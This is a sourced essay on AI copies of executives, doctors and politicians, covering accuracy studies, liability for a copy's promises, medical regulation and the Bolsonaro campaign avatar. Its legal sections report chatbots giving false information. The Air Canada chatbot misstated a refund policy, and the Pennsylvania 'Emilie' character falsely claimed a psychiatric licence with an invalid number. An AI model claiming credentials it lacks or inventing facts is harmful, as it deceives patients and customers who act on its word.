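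But the extra material did not improve the copies' predictions of choices with money at stake. Participants played games in which they decided, for instance, how much money to share with someone else. The copies' average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 for people repeating their own choices. The copies also remained more rational than the participants. For a stand-in that might commit its principal to something, this is the most worrying result, because the extra material improved predictions of what people say they think but not of what they do.

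*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports the most favorable results. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 members of a German household survey and tested them on 183 questions withheld from the twins' data. With the open-weight models Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, the best accuracy was 0.788 on the measure that Peng and colleagues used, and the best correlation was 0.590, roughly three times what Peng and colleagues found. Much of the difference is probably because the test questions came from the same survey as the twins' data, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote new studies. Gains shrank as Kinzinger and Hartmann added the last quarter of the data, and Guo and colleagues similarly found little benefit from messages more than about eight years old.

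General progress in AI might not make AI copies match people more closely. Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further to be a helpful assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the behaviour of 208,021 people in psychology experiments. The assistant versions predicted people's responses slightly worse than the versions without that further training, and in the Qwen family the gap grew with newer generations. Adding facts about each participant, such as age, education and questionnaire results, barely helped. Extra training on human behaviour did improve predictions, so the problem may be fixable, but a stand-in built on an ordinary commercial assistant won't get that benefit.

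So more data helps most where the principal has already expressed views on similar matters, and a stand-in that can search her past statements may report those views quite reliably. None of these experiments compared a stand-in's decisions at work with those of the executive it represents. A company could do so by withholding some of her past decisions from the copy, asking it to decide those cases, and giving the same cases to a generic model that knows only her job title. If the generic model agrees with her just as often, the personal material has made the copy sound like her without making it any better at matching her decisions.

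## Executives' stand-ins: Meta, Circle, Zoom and Klarna

A copy's poor judgment does little harm when it only reads a script, but matters more when it answers questions, because people may act on the answers. In May 2025, avatars of the chief executives of Zoom and the Swedish payments company Klarna read out remarks on their companies' quarterly results. Circle's copy of Jeremy Allaire talks with employees. Meta's planned copy of Mark Zuckerberg would talk with Meta's employees and might give them feedback. As far as public reports show, none of the four can sign or approve anything.

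| Copy | What it does | Made from | Audience | Disclosure | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna's Sebastian Siemiatkowski | Reads a script | His likeness and a script | Investors and the public | Opens by saying it is an AI avatar | Wide publicity; one reviewer found it stilted |
| Zoom's Eric Yuan | Reads a script | His likeness and a script | Investors | A colleague announces it, then the avatar does | Unclear |
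| Circle's Jeremy Allaire | Answers questions | Interviews, public writing, internal communications | More than 1,000 employees | Allaire presents it openly as an AI tool | Allaire is impressed; employees' views are unclear |
| Meta's Mark Zuckerberg | Would converse and might give feedback | His image, voice, mannerisms, public statements and recent thinking on strategy | Employees | Employees would presumably know | Still in development in May 2026 |

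### Scripted avatars on results calls

Klarna's avatar summarized the quarter in 83 seconds and began by disclosing that it was an avatar (Shibu, 2025, *Klarna’s CEO Used an AI Clone of Himself to Report Quarterly Earnings*). According to Zoom's prepared remarks, two days later a colleague told investors that Yuan was about to debut his custom avatar, and the avatar then repeated this. Neither company needed a model of how its chief executive thinks. Future Nexus' *Avatar CEOs Have Entered the Meeting* (2025) explains that such software turns a finished script into speech and video, which leaves little room for fabrication.

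Both companies also had something to promote. Siemiatkowski wanted to show that Klarna puts AI first, and Zoom sells the avatar software. Future Nexus found Klarna's speech somewhat stilted and suspected that viewers would remember the stunt longer than the figures. That is one reviewer's opinion, and it doesn't show whether investors trusted the figures less.

Customers Bancorp, a Pennsylvania bank, disclosed its avatar much later. In April 2026 an AI clone of its chief executive, Sam Sidhu, spoke to investors and analysts for nearly half an hour before the real Sidhu joined the call and told them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026). One analyst, Kelly Motta, was "still recovering from the shock" when it was time for questions. Listeners now had reason to wonder about the other speakers, and the chief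 financial officer took care to say that his own presentation "was me the whole time".

The bank's shares fell 4% that day and recovered the next trading day. The bank had also just reported its results, including a bad apartment-development deal, so the fall is weak evidence of what investors thought of the clone.

Scripted avatars mainly save time. Mark Loehr, who runs the virtual-meeting company OpenExchange, told Future Nexus that he types his weekly message to staff instead of spending half an hour recording five minutes of video. The Swiss bank UBS went further and sent clients avatars of its analysts with scripts that AI had also generated, according to PYMNTS's *Executives Using AI Avatars Face a Patchwork of Regulations*. If an analyst doesn't read such a script closely, their avatar could present a forecast they never made.

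### Copies that talk to staff

Allaire first used his copy, the "Jeremy Allaire skill", to help write drafts. He was so impressed that he opened it to the whole company, since he can't meet more than 1,000 people himself. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that employees can talk to it before they "bring something to me".

This could save everyone time, but it could also stop good ideas from reaching him. Suppose an employee asks the copy about a new product and it replies that Allaire wouldn't like it. If she drops the idea, he never learns that she had it, and nobody finds out whether the copy was right. Uzzi (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, raises a related concern about the AI tools chief executives use themselves. Answers once passed through several layers of staff, who might have objected or remembered an earlier failure. A tool that has learned from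 the executive's questions and assumptions may just make those assumptions sound more convincing.

This is less of a problem with Uber's copy of its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Staff practise presentations on "Dara AI" before giving them to him, according to HR Grapevine (2026). He can still correct any bad advice the copy gives.

Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandström, built an AI copy of himself for the opposite reason, to hear less from his staff. After budget cuts in 2024, he received more angry messages than he could easily answer. Mattes (2026), in *Boss Created An AI Version Of Himself*, reports that the chatbot is friendly, takes the blame and asks for forgiveness, and that the company then compiles the complaints into feedback. Sandström called it a "venting machine". One critic on TikTok described it as a complaint box that reports to the person the complaints are about.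 Some employees may find it easier to complain to software, but an apology that Sandström didn't make himself probably won't mean much to them.

People who build AI copies of themselves tend to like the copies more than the intended users do. Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge, trained a double on about two million words of his own material and thought it was "like magic". The Straits Times reports that his experience was otherwise similar to that of Lou Shipley, the Harvard lecturer whose students wanted to meet him instead of his double.

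### Meta's Zuckerberg character

Meta's project is the most ambitious of the four because it combines free conversation with a realistic moving face. The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff*, a Financial Times report from April 2026, relies on unnamed people familiar with the work. They said that Zuckerberg was helping to train and test the character himself, and that it was meant to make employees feel more connected to him. The work was at an early stage. Realistic characters need a lot of computing power, and without it their responses lag noticeably.

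In May 2026 HR Grapevine and SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, still described the character as in development. Its status since then is unclear. Some later coverage concerns a different system, a "CEO agent" that Zuckerberg has been using to find information. That system doesn't speak to staff as him.

A copy also might not make employees feel closer to him. Carr, in *Will AI Zuckerberg help employees feel more connected?*, points out that Meta was planning to cut thousands of jobs, partly because of its spending on AI, and asks what message the copy would send. Kenny Pyle, SHRM's lead technology analyst, raises a more practical problem. If the copy and an employee's manager give different advice, the employee needs to know whom to follow. If the copy gives no meaningful guidance, employees have little reason to talk to it, and it becomes a sort of mascot.

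### What managers and workers expect

Few people have worked under an AI copy of their own manager, so *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* relies on how people imagine it. The researchers ran six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers from technology, manufacturing, media, government and other fields. All but two participants were 33 or younger. Participants recalled times when a manager's presence or absence had mattered, then wrote short stories in which a copy took the manager's place. The rest of the group responded as if they worked there. A study like this can show what people might hope for or fear, but not how common those views are or whether the fears would come true.

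Many of the hopes concerned routine work. One manager imagined her avatar attending an important meeting, with talking points she had uploaded, on the day of a family emergency. Others would let a copy approve invoices, expense claims or leave. A worker described having to explain her visa situation to a manager, who then had to explain it to his own manager and to human resources. The group thought a copy could remember the details and pass them on. Some thought workers would ask a copy for things they wouldn't dare ask a manager for.

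The workers mostly feared losing contact with the real manager. If a copy came to a one-on-one meeting, some would conclude that they weren't worth the manager's time. "Why would I respect you?" one asked. Another pointed out that weekly updates and casual chats are how people earn promotions. Managers and workers could also value the same meeting differently. A vice president considered induction sessions a repetitive waste of time, while a worker early in her career said that was when she would most want a real person.

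Several participants preferred a cartoon or a glowing orb to a realistic face because it seemed less deceptive, and one manager found a perfect imitation of someone's speech uncanny. Meta, by contrast, is pursuing a closer likeness. Another manager suggested that each copy display its level of authority, so that people know which of its instructions count. Participants also wanted workers to have a protected right to ask for a human, although some expected companies to replace workers who did.

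In one story, a worker figures out what his boss's copy is trying to achieve and exploits this to get his team a bigger budget. This suggests that if a copy has a say over money, the company would need to protect it from staff as well as outsiders.

### If a copy promises a supplier a renewal

Sam Liang, chief executive of the meeting-software company Otter, told Future Nexus, "Anything the avatar CEO says, the real CEO should take responsibility for." Otter was developing a meeting avatar, which was still a prototype in June 2025 according to Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025). Liang's rule is convenient for a company that plans to sell avatars, because it makes the customer responsible. It is still sensible for a scripted avatar, since the executive can read the script first, but it is harder to apply to an avatar that makes up its own answers.

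Suppose a manufacturer invites its suppliers to question an AI copy of its chief executive. The copy tells a packaging supplier that its contract will be renewed for two years. The supplier buys a $50,000 machine to handle the work, and then the manufacturer drops the supplier.

The supplier could first argue that the manufacturer agreed to a renewal. It would need to show that the copy had apparent authority to renew contracts. The invitation would help, as would the chief executive's position, since suppliers expect a chief executive to be able to make such deals. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because an "electronic agent" was involved, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound. The supplier might still lose if, for example, the copy never mentioned a price or the old contract required a signed document for any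 renewal.

If the supplier wins, the manufacturer has to pay, but the chief executive normally doesn't, because someone who openly makes a contract on a company's behalf is not a party to it. So Liang's rule is usually wrong about who is liable under a contract.

The supplier could also argue that the manufacturer carelessly gave it false information. This was the basis for the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline tried to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded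 Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and because it rests on negligence, it doesn't settle whether a chatbot can commit a company to a new contract. The type of claim can make a large difference to the damages. If two more years of business would have earned the supplier $400,000 in profit, a contract claim could recover that amount. A negligence claim would usually recover only what the supplier lost by relying on the statement, which here is the price of the machine minus its resale price.

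### Whether a disclaimer helps

Telling the supplier that it is dealing with an AI is of little use, because it doesn't limit what the AI may promise. Klarna's avatar said it was an avatar, but viewers would still have taken its figures to be Klarna's.

A notice that only the purchasing department can renew contracts is much more useful. A supplier who has read it can't easily claim to have believed that the copy could renew one. The notice should appear in the conversation itself, before the supplier spends any money. Air Canada pointed out that its chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another. The manufacturer would also have to follow its own notice. If its managers regularly honor renewals the copy has promised, the next supplier can argue that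 the notice doesn't describe how the company works.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes falls somewhere in between. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about its limits and the journalist had not believed the claim. But the manufacturer invited the supplier to ask the copy about its business, and the copy is only useful if people can rely on at least some of its answers. I expect a court would give a general warning less weight there, though the two cases involve different countries and different legal claims.

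### If a copy misinforms investors

Suppose the copy tells investors that a large customer has signed a contract when it hasn't. Taras Tymoshchuk, founder of the software firm Geniusee, told PYMNTS that in many countries it is unclear who would be responsible for an avatar's mistake in a financial report. For a scripted avatar in the United States, the answer is fairly clear. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that, under the main rule against securities fraud, the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. So an executive who approves a script she knows is false can't blame the avatar for reading it.

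The case is harder if the copy invents the contract in answer to a question. Investors who sue under that rule must show that the defendant intended to deceive them or, in most courts, was at least reckless. The software's state of mind doesn't count, so they would need to prove this about the people behind it. They might show that earlier conversations contained invented figures and that executives left the copy running anyway. If the mistake was a complete surprise to those people, the claim would probably fail. The company could therefore have to pay a supplier who relied on the false statement but not an investor who did.

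Zoom read a warning about forecasts just before Yuan's avatar spoke, as companies often do at the start of a results call. A 1995 US law protects many forecasts from private lawsuits if the company identifies them as forecasts and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. That could cover a prediction about next year's sales, but not a false statement that a customer has already signed.

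A copy can also cause trouble by revealing accurate information that isn't public. Allaire's copy learned from internal communications, and Circle's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. If a copy like this revealed unpublished sales figures to analysts, the SEC's Regulation FD, a rule against selective disclosure, would require the company to publish them. For an accidental disclosure, the deadline runs from when a senior official learns of it. A human executive on the call would usually know straight away, but it might take weeks before anyone reads a copy's conversation.

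### The trouble with making the executive responsible

Liang's rule works best when the executive can check what the copy will say. Allaire is too busy to read every conversation that 1,000 employees have with his copy, and he wouldn't need the copy if he had that much time. Future Nexus expects executives to end up repeatedly correcting their avatars' promises.

The rule also does little for employees who follow a copy's advice. In the manager-copy workshops, one manager imagined returning to find he had "carried a lot of blame" for things his copy had said. But a worker thought that if she revised her work on the copy's advice and it went wrong, she would probably be blamed. Her fear seems reasonable, because a manager can say that the copy misunderstood him, and he has more influence than she does over whose account the company believes. A company could address this by promising in writing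 not to penalize employees for following advice that falls within the copy's scope.

Finally, the executive should answer for her own copy and not for a fraudster's. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, told PYMNTS that executives who use avatars teach the people they deal with to trust synthetic faces. If a supplier says the copy promised a renewal, the manufacturer needs complete records to show that its own copy never did. The same records may be the supplier's best evidence if the copy did make the promise.

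## Doctors' stand-ins: Duan Tao's AI copy on a Chinese health app

Duan Tao, an obstetrician at Shanghai East Hospital with more than 10 million social media followers, has an AI copy that answers questions about pregnancy. It runs on a health app from Ant Group, the company behind the Chinese payment service Alipay. Ant launched the app as AQ in June 2025 and renamed it Ant Afu that December. Most people who consult Duan's copy will probably never meet him, whereas Circle's employees can check a doubtful answer from Jeremy Allaire's copy with Allaire himself.

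### What the copy does

Duan chose the training material himself, according to AFP (2026). It included textbooks, clinical case studies and content from his social media accounts, which was meant to capture his tone. The copy can't prescribe medication, and Ant says it is not a substitute for treatment.

Duan estimates that about 70% of patients' questions are basic ones about pregnancy, and often repetitive (Qian, 2025, *Ant Afu Has Become China's Top AI Health Management App*). One woman in Shanghai told AFP that Duan's AI copy settled disagreements with her husband during her first pregnancy, such as whether they could use cooking wine. Since the birth, she has asked the app's AI copies of pediatricians about rashes, partly because she worries that her baby will catch something at a hospital.

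By December 2025 Duan's copy had completed 160,000 consultations, 24% of them with men, according to Qian. AFP gives the same number for patients, not consultations. One patient can have many consultations, and it is unclear what Ant counts as a consultation.

Either way, Duan could not have handled this many consultations himself. He told AFP that people in China often wait all morning for a three-minute appointment. At that length, 160,000 consultations would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. He is therefore unlikely to have read more than a small share of the copy's answers.

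The ban on prescribing is clear, but it doesn't cover all dangerous advice about medicines, because many patients already have medicines at home. In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. No court has tested the claim, and ChatGPT is not a copy of a doctor. But a copy that can't prescribe could still give this kind of advice unless its maker blocks that too.

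### A copy that hands the patient over

Alipay introduced an earlier AI copy of a doctor in September 2024, modeled on Zhang Tao, a vascular surgeon at Peking University People's Hospital. According to Peking University, it was trained on vascular surgery literature and guidelines, medical records and consultations from Zhang's practice, and his team's corrections to the AI's answers. The copy can reply in his voice. A patient who needs more help can switch to Zhang, who receives a summary of the conversation. After he makes a diagnosis, the copy can explain test reports and send medication reminders.

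Zhang sees the copy as a filter. Earlier online services brought more patients to the best-known doctors and added to their workload, and he wants to see the patients who really need him.

This is safer than a copy that only answers questions, because a licensed doctor makes the diagnosis. But patients the copy filters out still rely on its judgment alone. If it mistakes a blood clot in someone's leg for a strained muscle, that person may never ask for Zhang. The copy's summary can also mislead Zhang, for example by leaving out that the patient takes a blood thinner.

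Duan's copy may also hand some cases over to humans. Chen (2025), in *Chinese Fintech Giant Ant Launches AI Health Assistant*, describes another copy on the same app, of Mao Hongjing, who treats depression, anxiety and sleep disorders in Hangzhou. Patients with noticeable symptoms can then consult Mao online or book a visit. Ruby Wang (2026), in *When the Algorithm Starts Seeing the Patient First*, reports that doctors' copies on the large Chinese platforms can pass complex cases to humans for review. It is unclear how Duan's copy would recognize a complex case or who would take it over.

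### No independent test

There appears to be no published independent evidence on how accurate Duan's and Zhang's copies are, whether patients understand what they are talking to, or how closely anyone supervises the copies. Public information comes mostly from Ant, participating doctors and a few interviews with users. The 160,000 consultations show that people want the service, but they don't measure the quality of its answers.

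AFP notes that other chatbots can match doctors in exam conditions but do less well in messier real conversations. A patient may leave out an important detail because she doesn't know it matters.

An average accuracy score would also hide the most important errors. If the copy gave good answers in 99% of its 160,000 consultations, the other 1,600 would be bad. Bad answers about cooking wine would probably do little harm. But a severe headache with blurred vision late in pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. If the copy told a woman with these symptoms that she only needed rest, she could die. A useful test would have independent obstetricians grade a random sample of conversations and separately measure how often the copy sends women with warning signs to a hospital.

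### A trusted face on answers the doctor never saw

The main ethical criticism comes from Miranda Qianyu Wang (2026), who argues in *The ethics of Ant Afu* that patients may rely on the app's answers more than they should because using it feels like a consultation. The app shows the real doctor's photograph, offers simulated phone calls in an AI version of the doctor's voice, and asks follow-up questions as a doctor would. She doubts that a standard disclaimer can counteract the experience of "seeing a doctor", especially in places with few specialists. About 55% of the app's users live in China's smaller or less developed cities.

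She adds that patients expect a doctor to warn them what to watch for and to be accountable if something goes wrong. Software can list warning signs well, but making it accountable is harder.

Her other concern is the app's commercial ties. It connects users to pharmacies and insurance services affiliated with Ant or Alibaba, as well as to public hospitals. Ant says it doesn't run ads and that commercial factors don't affect how it ranks doctors. But the app still has to suggest a hospital or pharmacy as the next step, and users can't easily see why it suggested that one. If the suggestion comes in Duan's voice, they may take it for his medical opinion.

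Duan replies that the app gives good answers to people who could never get an appointment with him. For a woman in a small town, the alternative to his copy is usually a web search or a long wait for a short appointment with someone else. If the copy gives better advice than either of those, taking it away would hurt her.

But this argument only supports offering the software. Ant could give the same answers through a plainly labeled chatbot with no photograph or cloned voice, and the woman would have the same access. To justify using the doctor's likeness, Ant would have to show that it improves the answers or makes people more likely to follow good ones. It might do both. Duan told AFP that he had concerns at first because "I value my personal reputation", so he has a reason to choose the training material carefully and to pull out if the copy does badly. A frightened patient may also be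 more willing to go to the hospital if a doctor she trusts seems to be telling her to. But she would also be more willing to follow bad advice. Until someone measures how often the advice is bad, the criticism seems stronger than the defense.

### Why a doctor can't simply delegate

A chief executive can let a colleague negotiate a contract for her without a license, but a medical license is personal. A doctor can ask a nurse to take a patient's blood pressure, but the nurse has her own training and answers to her own regulator, whereas software has no license that a regulator could revoke.

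China's national rules on online care reflect this. The National Health Commission's *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）* (2022), or trial rules for supervising online diagnosis and treatment, require doctors to verify their identity before seeing a patient, to ensure that they provide the care themselves. Neither other people nor AI software may pose as the doctor or take the doctor's place. The doctor who sees the patient must write any prescription, and the rules forbid using AI to generate one automatically. Hunan province repeated that ban in February 2025, according to Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025).

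These rules appear to forbid Duan's copy from treating anyone. It can operate because they cover "diagnosis and treatment", and Qian reports that apps like Afu do neither. That distinction is hard to maintain in a conversation. A mother might ask for general information about what usually causes rashes, then send a photograph of her baby's rash and ask whether it is dangerous, which is close to asking for a diagnosis. Chen reports that the app can assess skin diseases from images.

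The same line determines what protection she gets. For online treatment, the national rules require the hospital to keep records of text, audio and video exchanges for at least three years. They also make a hospital legally responsible if it runs the online service under its own license. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Measures of Shanghai Municipality for the Administration of Internet Hospitals* (2024) contain the same rule on responsibility. If her conversation with the copy doesn't count as treatment, these protections may not apply, even if it felt like treatment to her.

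Suppose Duan's copy tells the woman with the headache and blurred vision to rest, and she has a seizure the next day. Nobody examined her, and Duan doesn't know she exists, so he could argue that she was never his patient and he owed her no duty of care, the legal obligation to treat a patient with reasonable skill. Ant could point to its statement that the copy does not replace treatment.

A medical regulator could discipline Duan, but it would have to decide what he did wrong. Because he lent his name and reputation to the system but didn't give the advice himself, it would be fairer to charge him with failing to supervise it. Even that charge would be only partly fair, because Ant controls the software. Ruby Wang describes a similar problem for doctors who receive patients from an AI-supported platform. The doctor is responsible for the final decision, even though other people designed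 the system that summarized the patient's history and ranked the urgency.

Zhang's arrangement is clearer once he takes over, because he can question or examine the patient and is responsible for his decisions. Until then, his copy raises the same problem as Duan's.

### Fake doctors and the AMA's seven principles

Fraudsters also use doctors' faces without permission. The fact-checking organization Full Fact found hundreds of deepfakes of real doctors and academics promoting health products, according to Narang (2026), in *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk*. An essay in Think Global Health describes a chatbot that claimed to be a real doctor and gave a real California physician's license number. A patient who looked up that number would have found a genuine license but could not have learned from it who was using the number.

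The essay also warns that a hospital or company might keep using a doctor's copy after the doctor has left or changed their mind. The authorized copy would then become an impersonation, and patients would see no difference.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, published seven principles in 2026 in *AI-Generated Deepfakes*. They are only proposals and don't bind anyone in China, but they are the most detailed standard available for a copy like Duan's.

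| AMA principle | What it asks for | Duan's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity is a protected right | No use of a doctor's likeness beyond what the doctor agreed to | He agreed to the copy; the terms are not public |
| No deceptive impersonation | No misleading use of a doctor's identity without consent | He consented, so the ban doesn't apply |
| Informed, revocable consent | Separate consent that states the use, place, purpose and duration | He opted in; his right to withdraw is unclear |
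| Labels and transparency | A plain label, a digital watermark and a warning before the conversation | Ant presents it as an AI avatar; the rest is unclear |
| Shared responsibility | Labels, fast takedowns and no health professional titles for AI content | Fails if the copy calls itself a doctor |
| Enforcement | Audit logs, help for doctors and a federal agency with real powers | Ant's logs and complaint process are unclear |
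| Little burden on doctors | Doctors should not have to police misuse of their identity | Unclear who looks for fakes of Duan |

The ban on deceptive impersonation applies only "absent informed, affirmative consent", so it would not cover Duan's authorized copy even if a patient wrongly believed that he had read her question. The AMA's labeling rules would have to prevent that mistake.

The ban on professional titles is harder to reconcile with the rest, because the AMA accepts that a doctor can consent to an avatar that talks to patients. Read literally, the ban would stop that avatar from calling itself "Dr. Duan". A more workable reading is that the avatar may not claim the title as its own but may name the doctor whose material it uses.

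None of the seven principles requires anyone to check the copy's medical advice, which is their largest gap. The AMA wrote them mainly to protect doctors from people who steal their identities, and a copy could satisfy all seven and still miss pre-eclampsia. Shannon Curtis, who leads policy development at the AMA's digital health center, told Narang that the association also wants regulators to update the rules for health chatbots and ban them from claiming to be licensed professionals.

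### US laws on chatbots that pose as clinicians

Several US states restrict such claims, though their lawmakers were mostly thinking of chatbots with no doctor involved. These laws are harder to apply to a copy that a licensed doctor has approved.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) comes closest to covering a doctor's AI copy. One of its two provisions extends existing bans on using professional titles without a license to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles. A licensed doctor who deploys her own copy could argue that this provision doesn't apply to her because she has the license. A technology company that runs the copy for her would find that argument harder to make.

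The law also forbids any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice, and this provision has no exception for a doctor's consent. Suppose a California doctor named Lee approves a copy that tells patients, "I'm Dr. Lee, and I've looked at your results." This probably breaks the law despite her approval, because it implies that she is giving the advice herself. The copy would probably be legal if it instead introduced itself as an AI system trained on Dr. Lee's writing and added that she has not seen the conversation.

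Her photograph and cloned voice are not obviously terms, letters or phrases, so the law may not cover these features, which Miranda Qianyu Wang finds most persuasive. A separate California law helps a little. With some exemptions, it requires clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information to say so and explain how to reach a human.

Oregon's law is stricter but much narrower. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025) bars any "nonhuman entity" from using eight titles, including registered nurse and nurse practitioner. It has no exception for consent, so a nurse practitioner could not authorize an AI copy of herself to use her title. But the list omits "doctor" and "physician", so the law would not affect a copy of Duan.

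Other states regulate what the software does rather than the title it uses. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. The Illinois law bars even licensed therapists from letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations with their clients. An AI copy of a doctor like Mao could therefore be illegal there if it offered therapy, even if he had clearly approved it.

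In May 2026 Pennsylvania used a much older law to sue the company behind Character.AI, a site where users create chatbot characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a character called Emilie, which the site presented as a "Doctor of psychiatry". A state investigator told it that he felt sad, empty and tired. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to have a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

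In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, White (2026) reports that chatbots on five sites other than Emilie's also gave a journalist false Pennsylvania license numbers, although on some sites the journalist had to set up the doctor character first.

The state's case rests on its decades-old Medical Practice Act, as Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* explains. The act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practice medicine or claim to be authorized to. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. A win for the state would not settle whether a doctor's approved copy is legal, because Emilie had no license and no doctor had approved it. If a Pennsylvania doctor approved a copy of herself, the copy could give a genuine license number. She could argue that she was practicing medicine through a tool, and the state could reply that the company running the copy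 was practicing without a license.

Duan would have a weaker defense if his copy treated patients in Pennsylvania, because he isn't licensed there and his approval can't give the copy a license he doesn't have. Doctors who see patients by video face the same limit, but they can ask where a patient is and decline to continue. A copy will do that only if its makers program it to.

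## Politicians' stand-ins: the Bolsonaro avatar and AI Mark

A doctor can't give an AI copy a medical license he doesn't hold. A campaign event in Brazil in July 2026 raised the question of whether a similar limit applies to speech, when an AI copy of a politician made an endorsement that a court had forbidden the politician to make.

On July 25 the Liberal Party (PL) held its national convention in São Paulo to nominate Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, was under house arrest, serving a 27-year sentence for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. An AI avatar of the father spoke in his place for 46 seconds on a giant screen. "What you see here is not me," it told the crowd (Stan, 2026, *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway*). It said it was an AI simulation of his image and voice, then asked the audience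 to welcome "the person I chose to replace me".

Listeners knew that Bolsonaro was not speaking live, but they did not learn who had written the words or whether he had agreed to them.

### Did Bolsonaro approve it?

Bolsonaro's lawyers say he didn't. The terms of his house arrest ban him from using phones or social media and from making public statements, according to News Central TV's *Bolsonaro Denies Deepfake Campaign Video* (2026). Earlier in 2026, Flávio posted a handwritten message from his father online. Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who oversees the sentence, responded by barring Flávio from visiting for 90 days. He also banned the release of any electoral statement by Bolsonaro, by any means, including through other people.

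After the convention, Moraes gave the lawyers 48 hours to say whether Bolsonaro had authorized the video. Correio Braziliense's *Vídeo de IA* (2026) points out that either answer would cause trouble. Moraes wrote that if Bolsonaro had authorized it, that would be a serious new breach and could send him back to prison. If he hadn't, Flávio and the party had disobeyed the court, and the video might also be an illegal deepfake.

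The lawyers replied that Bolsonaro had not authorized the video and could not have done so, because the court had cut him off from visitors. They also said that his sons had openly used his image in politics since his presidency and that he had never objected. They put this down to the "natural bond of trust between father and children". According to *Brazil’s Bolsonaro is barred from this year’s election* (Brito and Magalhaes, 2026), the newspaper O Globo had already reported that nobody told Bolsonaro about the video in advance.

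The denial is weak evidence, since a "yes" could have put him back in prison. It also doesn't rule out that he had given his sons a more general permission. Under the American rules on actual authority, his sons' years of using his image without objection from him might support a reasonable belief that he wanted the video made. But Brazilian law may differ, and someone who lets his son print his face on a poster hasn't necessarily agreed to let that son write speeches for him.

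José Jance Marques, a lawyer who researches AI at the University of Brasília, thought the denial could not be true. He said nobody could have made the video without Bolsonaro's participation, because platforms that clone people require the person to read out phrases and codes in a live check (Souza, 2026, *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE*). That is a good argument only if the makers used such a platform, and it is unclear what they used. Open-source software doesn't have to include any check, and there are many hours of public video of a former president to work from.

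If the makers did use one of the two main platforms, HeyGen or ElevenLabs, that platform should have a record of the check. Both companies have agreed to share information with Brazil's electoral court. It is unclear whether anyone asked them about this video.

So there is no public proof that Bolsonaro approved this particular speech, and no sign that he minded it.

### Can a person authorize what a court forbids him to do?

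Bolsonaro almost certainly could not have lawfully authorized the avatar. The court had banned electoral statements made through other people by any means, so giving permission would have broken the order. A narrower ban would have achieved little, because he could have dictated a speech and let software read it. Jance Marques made the same point, adding that Bolsonaro could not take part in the election even indirectly because his conviction had suspended his political rights.

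The limits on what Bolsonaro's family may do without his permission are less clear. Supporters can normally praise a convicted politician, quote his old speeches or wear a mask of his face. The avatar went further by delivering new statements in the first person, as if he were speaking. Moraes treated that as disobedience by Flávio and the party, which means no version of the video would have been lawful. His approach closes an obvious loophole, but it also restricts the speech of people who are not serving a sentence.

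In August, Bolsonaro's lawyers asked the court to lift the ban on Flávio's visits and argued that the limits on political statements violated free expression. Moraes gave the prosecutor general five days to comment, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Moraes dá 5 dias para PGR opinar sobre recurso de Bolsonaro* (2026). It is unclear how the Supreme Court handled that appeal or the video. Ivar Hartmann, a law professor at Insper in São Paulo, had told Brito and Magalhaes that Bolsonaro was unlikely to face penalties because he could argue that he neither recorded nor authorized the message.

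The handwritten message was much harder to disown than the avatar. Someone silenced by a court may therefore prefer a copy nobody can trace to him, and he has no reason to help anyone prove that he authorized it. The principal in this case was safer without such proof, whereas most proposals for authenticating stand-ins assume an honest principal who wants it.

### Brazil's ban on election deepfakes

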